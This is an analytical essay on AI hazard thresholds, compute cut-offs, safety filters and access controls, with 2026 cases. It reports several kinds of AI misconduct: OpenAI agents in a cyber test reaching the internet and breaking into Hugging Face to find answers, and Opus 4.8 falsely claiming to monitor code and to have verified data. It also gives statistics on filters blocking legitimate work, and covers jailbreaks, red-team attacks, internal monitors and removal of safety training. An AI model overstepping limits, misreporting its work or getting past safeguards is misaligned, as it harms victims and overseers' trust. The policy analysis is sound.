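For now, they only describe what a biological threshold would require. A panel of experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage and state their uncertainty. A simulation would combine these estimates, and the model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the simulated improvement exceeded a set level, such as a doubling. The improvement would also have to come mainly from the difficult later stages, for which no panel estimates exist yet.

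## Would a cut-off on general ability or training compute do as well?

Nobody can yet put a number on the biological threshold, but general ability and training compute are already measured numerically. If hazardous skill mostly rises with general competence, a law or company policy could use one of these numbers instead of a hazard test. Lawmakers have done something like this with training compute, and Anthropic has sometimes judged a model by whether a stronger one was already known to be safe enough. For automated AI research, companies look at how fast general ability is growing.

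### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute is fairly easy to estimate. For a standard language model, it is about:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

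That is just above the cut-off in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act places extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough. It can also designate a model below the cut-off, for instance because of its benchmark results or its number of business users.

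Compute is therefore a proxy for general competence here, and only indirectly for any particular hazard. A provider that used its compute badly and got a mediocre model has an obvious argument for an exception. It is less clear that showing a strong model lacked only the skills needed for weapons would be enough, because systemic risk covers other harms too.

California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its cut-off at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. It has no similar procedure for exceptions, but it doesn't label a model dangerous for crossing the cut-off. A developer above the cut-off with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The law therefore uses compute to determine which developers must look for hazards, and relies on their own tests to establish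 whether a model has them.

Compute suits this purpose because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas a hazard test needs a finished or nearly finished model. The compute figure also can't be distorted by a poor test harness or a model's refusals. Among the 2024 models, compute correlated closely with hazardous knowledge.

### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

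That correlation comes from models of roughly the same period, so it doesn't show whether the same amount of computation will produce the same skill a few years later. It will almost certainly produce more, because developers keep finding better training methods. To explain its threshold for AI research, Anthropic uses an example in which efficiency triples every year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would require 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Soon after that, a model just as dangerous as the original would fall below even the EU's cut-off.

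Meanwhile, the strongest developers use more computation every year. A fixed cut-off therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the best, and misses a growing number that are as capable as those it once covered but were trained more efficiently. The Commission can change the EU's cut-off, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year. But they first need to decide what the cut-off is for, because it has to rise over time to pick out the most advanced models and fall to mark a fixed level of danger.

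Neither law counts the compute a customer uses to run a finished model, although raising the token limit can greatly increase a model's success rate on cyber tasks without changing its training compute.

### A lower cut-off for biological models

An earlier American rule included a compute threshold meant to be specific to one hazard. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about the training, ownership and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the cut-off was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

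A separate cut-off for biological design tools made sense because they are much smaller than leading language models and carry a different kind of risk. Anterola and colleagues distinguish language models, which mostly make information easier to get, from biological design tools such as AlphaFold 2 and ProteinMPNN, which can affect the design of the biological agent itself. A model could be very good at designing proteins but unable to write a letter, so an index of general ability would rank it near the bottom.

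However, the type of training data is only a rough guide to the hazard. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Training it still took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the limit in the revoked order. AlphaFold 2 took far less than 10²³, so the order would not have covered it. The order also would not have covered a general chat model with a large amount of virology in its training data, because biological sequences would not be its main material. A rule based on which sequences a model had learned from would match the hazard more closely, but regulators would have to inspect the data, and the rule would be much less simple.

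### Reasoning from a stronger model

A cut-off on general ability avoids the problem of efficiency because it is based on what the training achieved. Anthropic used a relative version in May 2026. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had already tested the stronger Mythos Preview with experts and uplift trials and judged it to be below CB‑2, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Opus 4.8 was weaker overall, so the company concluded that it was also below CB‑2. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests in biology and held no dedicated expert sessions on chemical weapons.

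This reasoning saves scarce experts' time. It holds if the verdict on the stronger model was right and the weaker model is no better at the hazardous capability being tested. A lower general score alone doesn't establish the second condition, and Anthropic's results show how loose the connection between general scores and hazardous capability can be.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
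| Anthropic's index of general capability (11 tests) | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| Pathogens, out of 10, for which its DNA designs evaded screening | 7 | 0 |
| RNA task, correlation of predictions with measurements, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA task, same correlation, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced at the first attempt | 78.8% | 83.1% |
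| Firefox 147, attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are less than three points apart on the general index, but Mythos Preview wrote a complete Firefox exploit eight times as often. A cut-off on the index would have to fall within that gap to treat them differently. Opus 4.8, which scored lower on the index, was also worse at writing exploits, perhaps because Anthropic had deliberately avoided training it on cyber tasks. The lower-scoring model could have been the better one at exploits if Anthropic had trained only that model on them. For cyber, Anthropic ran four separate tests rather than inferring the risk from general ability.

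In biology, Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two measures, and Anthropic gave reasons for discounting both. In one test, a model has to design DNA fragments that could be assembled into a virus and would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview scored zero mainly because it chose a reasonable approach that the grading script wrongly penalised. If so, the comparison shows very little, since nobody knows how Mythos Preview would have done with a fair grader. Anthropic adds that it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

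The other exception was predicting how well RNA sequences perform a function. Anthropic argues that someone designing a sequence would make only the most promising candidates, so the ranking of the best few matters most, and Opus 4.8 did much worse on that ranking. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic had not reported this measure in earlier system cards, and it reversed the result of the old one. The conclusion would have been more convincing if Anthropic had chosen the measure in advance.

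If hazard and general scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.875, as they did for WMDP biology, the model with the lower general score in a random pair would have the higher hazard score about 16% of the time. At a correlation of 0.65, which is more plausible among leading models, this would happen about 27% of the time. If the two models were also close in general ability, the order would be even less certain.

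The inference is stronger for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview than for a random pair of models. The same company made both and compared them directly on many relevant tasks, and Mythos Preview did better on most of them. The inference would be much weaker for models from different companies, or for a model with extra training in one field.

A weaker model can pose a greater risk even when it has less hazardous skill. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, while anyone could use Opus 4.8. A conclusion about ability carries over from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8, but a conclusion about risk may not, because risk also depends on the safeguards and on who has access. Anthropic applied its CB‑1 safeguards to Opus 4.8 and separately considered some new risks from general access, such as a misaligned model undermining the work of other AI companies.

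The inference can't help with the strongest model, because there is no stronger model to compare it with. Someone still has to run the full hazard tests on that model.

### When general competence is the hazard

General ability is a much more natural measure for automated AI research, where the worry is that models will speed up the development of stronger models. Faster progress would give defenders less time to prepare for every other danger and developers less time to understand the systems they were building.

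Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research. Version 3.2 of its policy, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, sets the mark for such an acceleration at double the normal rate, or as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. If computation and efficiency normally each triple in a year, a developer's effective resources grow ninefold. At double the rate, they would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on things such as the supply of chips.

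For Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied largely on everyday experience. It has stopped reporting results from its automated research tasks because recent models beat the best human results on many of them. Instead, the system card describes five failures that staff flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes for errors after the monitoring program had stopped. In another, it told a researcher that it had verified which model produced a dataset, and it was wrong.

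These examples make it hard to believe that Opus 4.8 could replace a senior researcher. But Anthropic acknowledges that they don't settle whether a model with such flaws could still greatly speed up research. A fast but unreliable assistant can be useful if people check its work.

Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the acceleration itself. They want a common minimum threshold that fits the wording of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they set it at AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend, for at least three months. They calculate:

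speed-up = (rise in general capability ÷ time between two models) ÷ normal rate of rise

The normal rate must come from a fixed period in the past. If it came from recent models, a steady acceleration would keep raising the normal rate and might go undetected.

They apply the formula to Mythos Preview, which scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the index rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose by 16.4 points a year. The speed-up is therefore 2.66, well short of the threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed to score about 175 to cross it.

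The result is above Anthropic's mark of two, however. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview was below its threshold, because it had not observed a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Both judgements can be right, since a few months of fast progress might have come from more computation or the timing of releases. But the decision then rested on how Anthropic explained the measured rate, not on the rate itself.

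Anterola and colleagues can reconcile twofold and fivefold acceleration by counting the extra progress each produces. Twice the normal rate for a year gives two years' progress, one more than expected. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months' progress, which is also a year more than expected. But their threshold is based only on speed, so a company that kept up four times the normal rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress without ever crossing it. Adding up the extra progress over a fixed period would identify that company as well.

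The measure also comes late. A new model's score reflects the help developers had from earlier models, so by the time the rate reaches five, developers already have a better model to help build the next one. A company could delay a release to make its progress look slower, and outsiders often don't know when it began using a model internally. For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues call their proposal a floor, and companies could act earlier.

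They also argue that a sharp acceleration calls for more caution even if AI did not cause it, because other risks would grow faster too. This is a good argument for watching a general index, but the threshold would then detect rapid progress of any kind rather than automated research.

### Measuring cyber capability directly

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

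The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The agencies had 60 days. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August it had met the deadline, but it would not reveal the framework's contents. The threshold is also classified, and the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and lists which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

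Nolan (2026) gives a partial answer in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Washington's framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing for companies told Nolan that the last two terms had no clear definition. The framework appears to exclude models with downloadable weights.

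If these reports are accurate, the framework has lost some of the advantage of measuring the hazard directly. A small model trained specially on exploits could do very well on the cyber tests and still not count as state-of-the-art, if officials take that to mean general ability. The other reported condition concerns neither hazard nor competence. Making a model's weights downloadable doesn't make it any less able to hack, and the developer can't restrict access after release.

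The secrecy is useful because published test questions could end up in training data or show attackers what to try. But it prevents outsiders from checking choices that affect the score, such as the token limit. It also leaves a small developer unsure whether the rules apply to its next model.

Washington's later steps have mostly concerned companies' own controls. In September, six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement promising internal monitoring and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in December that the companies had promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, with a report due in 120 days. Its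 head said it was considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests keeping the hazard tests classified but adding a public screen based on compute or capability. Export controls already work this way. The government publishes figures such as processor speed, so companies know when they need to ask for a review, but keeps its assessment methods secret.

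Such a screen could have a much lower cut-off than a rule that restricts models outright. A false alarm would mean an unnecessary round of tests for the developer, while a missed model might never be tested. The rule for weighing these two mistakes therefore favours testing a model even when the probability of danger is small. The screen would still miss small specialised models, so regulators would need a separate criterion for those, such as their training data or their performance on a short public cyber test.

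## What follows once a model is placed above the line?

A public screen would only decide which models to test. If a developer then treats a model as dangerous, it usually adds filters. Ordinary customers are often the first to notice them, because the filters can block legitimate requests that look like harmful ones.

### How often filters interrupt ordinary work

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Opus 5 how often filters intervened on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult general tasks that a model carries out on the command line. Many are in science and engineering, such as computational biology, physics simulation and speeding up programs for graphics processors. Fable 5's filters flagged 42% of requests, in 26% of attempts. Opus 5's filters flagged 5% of requests, in 4% of attempts. The filters on OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol never intervened.

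A model receives many requests during one task. If 26% of the attempts contained at least 42% of the requests, those attempts averaged at least twice as many requests as the others. Fable 5's filters therefore mostly interrupted long tasks. One likely reason is that each request repeats the history of the task, so a passage that triggers the filter once may keep triggering it.

Fable 5's filters also cover biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, and some FrontierBench tasks come close to these subjects, so the 42% is not a false-alarm rate for cybersecurity alone. It probably also overstates how often the filters interrupt customers doing everyday office work.

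The interruptions seem to have lowered Fable 5's score. It earned 33.7% on the benchmark, against 44.4% for Opus 5, although the two models are about equal in general ability. Whenever the filters stopped Fable 5, a weaker model took over, Opus 4.8, which scores 18.7% on its own. If the interrupted attempts also averaged 18.7%, the rest would have averaged about 39%, and the filters would explain roughly half of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. This estimate is rough because the interrupted tasks may have been unusually hard or easy.

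Anthropic made Fable 5's filters this strict on purpose. When it announced the model's return after a temporary block, it explained that it sets the filters to stop some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic accepted many false alarms to avoid a few misses. A developer weighs the same two kinds of mistake when it sets a cut-off for a whole model.

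When attackers are rare, even a good filter stops more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and a filter stops 99% of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 99 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so 98% of the requests it stops are legitimate. If the developer cuts the false alarms by 85%, the filter still stops 749 legitimate requests, about 88% of all those it stops.

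### What happens to a blocked request

What happens when a request is blocked depends on how the customer reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the original arrangement for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged requests in place of Fable 5. Customers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

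The switch also caused trouble for evaluators, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had done.

At first, customers could not see the safeguards on requests about AI development. Anthropic had reasoned that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It also thought hidden ones could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Within days it called this the wrong trade-off and apologised, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

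A visible fallback is better for honest users, who know which model they are using and can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. But it also shows attackers where the boundary is. Anthropic's test of its cyber filters accounts for this by giving an automated attacker 400 calls, telling it each time whether it was blocked, and letting it return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic reports a very low success rate against both Fable 5 and Opus 5.

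### Refused in the middle of an attack

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters of computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company set out to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code.

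Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials listed in the log from leaving Hugging Face's systems.

The company did not name the models that had failed it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

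Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that relying on commercial models during an attack was dangerous because they might refuse to examine malicious code or flag the customer's account. He said open models "let us do that work without asking anyone’s permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restrictions on them. His company was more moderate in its disclosure, saying the experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models.

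David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued more broadly that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty. This is a good argument against limiting models on attack-log analysis, which GLM 5.2 did well enough. It doesn't apply to tasks on which the best closed models are still ahead, such as writing exploits for modern browsers, because a filter there may withhold something an attacker cannot get elsewhere.

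The attackers were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI explains that they got access to the internet during a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. It later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The filters stopped Hugging Face's investigation, while the attacking models ran inside a developer's test without the safeguards applied to customers' requests. Safeguards that begin only when a model goes on sale do not prevent attacks during testing.

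### Exemptions for verified defenders

Developers try to limit the damage to legitimate work by removing some filters for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts blocks on activities such as searching for vulnerabilities to earn bug bounties. Businesses can also apply to use Claude for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Programme members could use a less restricted version of Opus 5 from the day of its release. OpenAI's Daybreak works similarly.

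Mowshowitz found it baffling that Hugging Face had apparently used only the ordinary version of Claude, and blamed Hugging Face for the failure. An exemption might well have solved the problem, and a company that hosts so many AI models could have applied for one in advance. But many victims don't discover that they need help until an attack has begun. An exemption helps them little unless the developer can approve it within hours, at any time of the week.

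Even quick approval wouldn't suit every investigation, because attack logs can contain passwords and customer data that a company may be unwilling or legally unable to send to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model on their own equipment before they need it. A company with its own data centre can follow that advice more easily than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program.

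Verification can also let in the wrong people, such as a state posing as a business or an attacker who has taken over a verified customer's account. Stolen credentials were part of the attack on Hugging Face. The developer therefore still has to monitor verified accounts, though it can look for unusual behaviour instead of blocking every exploit.

Such schemes are probably the best available compromise for large security teams with predictable needs. To judge how well they work, outsiders would need to know how many applicants a developer accepts, how long approval takes and how often verified accounts misuse the model.

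### Fable 5 and the export controls of June 2026

According to Forlini, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports of a jailbreak in Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Fable 5 was already on the market, so its customers lost access to it. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT‑5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards.

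The block affected everyone who used Fable 5, including people who had never asked it about security. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5, but the block also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not offer to the general public.

Both models were back by early July. Anthropic (2026) said that a new filter stopped the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also said that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment also applied to the old safeguards, a single reported weakness had outweighed a good overall result.

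Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter caused more false alarms during routine programming and debugging. The company also promised to refine it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If DeepLearning.AI is right about which models Hugging Face tried, Fable 5 blocked the investigation only weeks after this change. The earlier filter might have blocked it too, since the requests were full of live attack code.

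The restriction therefore closed one known route around the filters, but everyone lost access to the model for a few weeks, and programmers faced more interruptions afterwards. It could hardly have achieved more, because no filter stops every jailbreak. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's safeguards and completed one of the harmful example tasks. If one successful jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, Opus 5 would have had to be withdrawn too.

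Anthropic now rates a jailbreak on four scales: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The jailbreak that Trajectory Labs found depended on prompts written for one task, so Anthropic does not expect it to work widely. A government could use scales like these to decide whether a weakness needs a quick repair or justifies withdrawing the model. But a developer has an incentive to rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor, so somebody else would have to check the ratings.

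### What the Critical rating changed for Astra

OpenAI made the decision about Astra itself, before release. After it warned on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, its own researchers were the first to lose access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of projects involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August because they had not yet moved to more secure computing environments. Safety and alignment research had priority for the move.

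OpenAI also extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computation as the work it monitors.

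The attack on Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to tighten its research systems, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused.

When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions from the first testers to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue level of its access programme. The public version would be harder to misuse than its predecessor. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

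A monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself can now interrupt ordinary users' tasks. If it stops a task in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who use the model through their own software, the task ends. Someone running an agent overnight could lose hours of work to a false alarm.

The release began less than four weeks after the warning, so the delay was short. Most of the lasting restriction was on who could use the advanced cyber functions.

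### What a few months are worth

Restricting a model achieves little once attackers can download another that is just as good. Recent estimates suggest that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Mythos Preview became available to selected organisations in April 2026, so if that is right, an open model with the same cyber skills would have appeared between August and November. An open equivalent of Astra would follow between January and April 2027.

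The gap may be smaller for other kinds of work. Forlini cites a report that GLM 5.2, released in mid-June, was on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.5, both less than two months old at the time. That comparison was not specific to hacking, and a model can match another on general tests but still be well behind at writing exploits.

The lag before an equally capable open model appears limits the benefit of restricting a model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that moving a model like Mythos Preview from public access to vetted customers prevents about $67.6 billion of harm a year. If an open model cancels the benefit after four to seven months, the total falls to between $23 billion and $39 billion. The estimate is very uncertain, and the benefit might fade more gradually, since many criminals would still find a commercial service easier to use than a model they have to run themselves.

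Those months help most if defenders use them to find and repair flaws. Once someone repairs a browser flaw, an open model released half a year later cannot exploit it in updated copies of the browser. Reported flaws rose after many software companies got access to Mythos Preview, which suggests that they used their head start, although larger budgets may explain part of the rise. A filter that also stops defenders therefore wastes some of the time that the restriction gains.

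### How a fixed line changes what developers do

A threshold also gives developers a reason to keep a model's score below it. Suppose filters block 10% of customers' requests to any model that scores 60 or more on a hazard test, and none to a model that scores lower. A developer whose model scores 61 can avoid the blocking by lowering the score by two points, even if the model becomes no safer.

The easiest way for a developer to keep a model below the line is to test it less thoroughly. Critics have documented weak elicitation in companies' published evaluations, but haste or a lack of expertise can also produce a poor test, and none of the published evidence shows that a company kept a score low on purpose. The incentive to test weakly also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer benefits from a weak test if it must add safeguards only when a test shows danger. Under precautionary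 classification, it must add them unless it can show that the model is safe, and a weak test makes that harder to show.

A different drawback of precautionary classification is that a developer has little reason to keep measuring once it has added the safeguards. Anthropic writes in the system card for Opus 5 that when safeguards are already in place, it matters less whether a model has really crossed the threshold, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. It may also leave out expensive work such as uplift trials for models that are not at the frontier. This saves money and experts' time, but outsiders learn less about what the models can do.

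A developer could also train a model to stay just below the line. So far this is a prediction, and the behaviour would be hard to detect. Economists look for similar behaviour in tax data by checking whether an unusual number of people report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins. That method uses millions of tax returns, whereas an AI evaluator may have only a dozen frontier models, tested in different ways.

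The same incentive can be useful if it leads a developer to leave out hazardous training. Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and the model was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Because the model was less capable of harm, Anthropic could give it cyber filters that the company calls "proportionally less restrictive", which made the product more convenient for customers. Anthropic expected these filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, which is consistent with the drop from 42% to 5% on FrontierBench.

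This shows that a developer can gain commercially from leaving out a dangerous skill, but not that a threshold caused the training choice, since Anthropic had no cyber threshold at the time. The public also benefits if the omission makes the model less useful to attackers, as removing exploit-writing practice does. Removing only the kinds of task that appear in a well-known test might lower the score but change little else. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by using private tests in a different form.

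Finally, a developer can change the line, and this has happened. OpenAI announced a revision of its framework in August 2026, when Astra was approaching the highest level. The changes it described would extend safeguards to training and internal use, which the attack on Hugging Face had shown to be necessary, though the timing invites suspicion. A revision that follows a new model can loosen or tighten the rules, so outsiders need to compare the old and new texts before drawing conclusions about the motive.

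### Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026

Anthropic's revision is a more difficult case because it removed commitments. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, including the discovery of new zero-day exploits and hard-to-detect network intrusions, but said that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were still unclear. As Anterola and colleagues note, version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either question. Anthropic still tests for cyber skills but is not required to act on any result.

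Anthropic had never had a working threshold here, so it gave up only a promise to define one. The timing was still awkward, because two months later it had Mythos Preview, whose cyber skills were strong enough for the company to limit access to selected organisations.

Anthropic's safeguards stayed strict even though it had no cyber threshold. Its Fable 5 had the strictest filters in the FrontierBench comparison, while the filters on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, never intervened. So a developer can apply strict safeguards without a written threshold. But Anthropic can relax Fable 5's filters at any time without breaking a public commitment, and a competitor under commercial pressure could do the same with its own.

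The new policy also weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argues that one company cannot make AI safe alone. Anterola and colleagues quote it calling safety "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on what several developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, dangerous models still appear, and the careful company has less money and influence to improve safety. Google DeepMind also says that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

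Anterola and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lower standards everywhere, because if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, the others come under pressure to match it. Every developer can say that it would pause if its competitors did. Under Anthropic's new condition, a pause would also be least likely when several companies are in a close race, which is when hurried decisions are most likely.

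OpenAI's training pauses in August are some evidence that a developer can stop temporarily without a binding agreement, even in a competitive market. But a few weeks' pause to repair security systems is much easier to sustain than a pause that lasts until somebody solves a difficult research problem, which Anthropic's old pledge could have required.

Both sides have reason to want a common minimum. If Anthropic is right that a pause by one developer achieves little, a rule for all developers would solve that problem. It would also stop the decline that Anterola and colleagues fear. They propose minimum thresholds that outsiders can measure in the same way at every company, and each company could still set stricter ones. These thresholds would be binding only if an oversight body could audit and penalize companies.

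### One step or several

Developers have already begun to replace the single step with graded treatment. In the earlier example, the share of blocked requests jumped from zero to 10% at a score of 60. If the share instead rose evenly from zero at a score of 50 to 10% at 70, an error of two points would change it by only one percentage point. Models just above and just below 60 would be treated almost the same, so luck in scoring would matter much less, and a developer would gain little by lowering a score by two points.

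Filters can also block some tasks and allow others within the same field. Fable 5's filters originally blocked searches for vulnerabilities in any software. Opus 5's filters allow everyone to search source code, the text that programmers write, but still block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that customers install. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. In Anthropic's own evaluation, Opus 5's filters caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests as Fable 5's and blocked far less defensive programming.

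This is good evidence that a well-chosen distinction can help users without helping attackers much, although Anthropic measured the result itself and used language models to grade the requests. Mowshowitz points out that the distinction better protects companies that share only compiled programs. The source code of Firefox, Linux and many other important programs is public, so an attacker can use Opus 5 to search them for flaws as easily as a defender can, though the attacker would still have to get past the block on writing exploits.

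In September, Anthropic extended the same permission to Fable 5.1, a stronger model, but widened the safety margin around the remaining blocks because the model's cyber skills had improved. A single capability threshold could not have loosened one part of the treatment while tightening another.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose grading access to models across the whole AI field. Models for learning would be limited in ability and open to everyone, including anonymous users. Those for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The most capable would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use and no downloadable weights.

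A model's tier would depend on four factors: its capability, how independently it can act, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. If the factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. This rule is cautious, but an error on any one factor could place a model too high. If each factor had an independent 10% chance of wrongly pushing a model into a higher tier, about a third of models would end up too high (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%). The proposal also replaces one disputed line with several that each have to be defended.

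Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, classify models. They consider companies' own classifications fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow. However, a national institute has authority only within its own country. If all governments had applied the proposal and placed GLM 5.2 in the top tier, Hugging Face could not have downloaded it, but if only the American government had done so, attackers could still have got the model from elsewhere.

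A simple fixed line is cruder than graded treatment, but outsiders can check whether a company crossed it and whether the promised safeguards followed. A small developer can also plan for one published line more easily than for an individual assessment. With graded treatment, a company makes dozens of small decisions about users, functions and margins, and it can loosen them one at a time without announcing a change of policy. Attackers may also find gaps between the grades, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into several permitted ones.

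These advantages matter most for minimum requirements, such as rules on when a company must test a model, report on it or secure its weights. Grading is more useful above that minimum, where the main problem is that filters meant to stop attackers also block programmers.

A fixed line may be the only workable choice when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Restrictions that vary by user or function require a developer that can check identities, adjust filters and withdraw access after release, and the developer can't do any of this once people have their own copies. Toh and Jain cite research in which a team removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.
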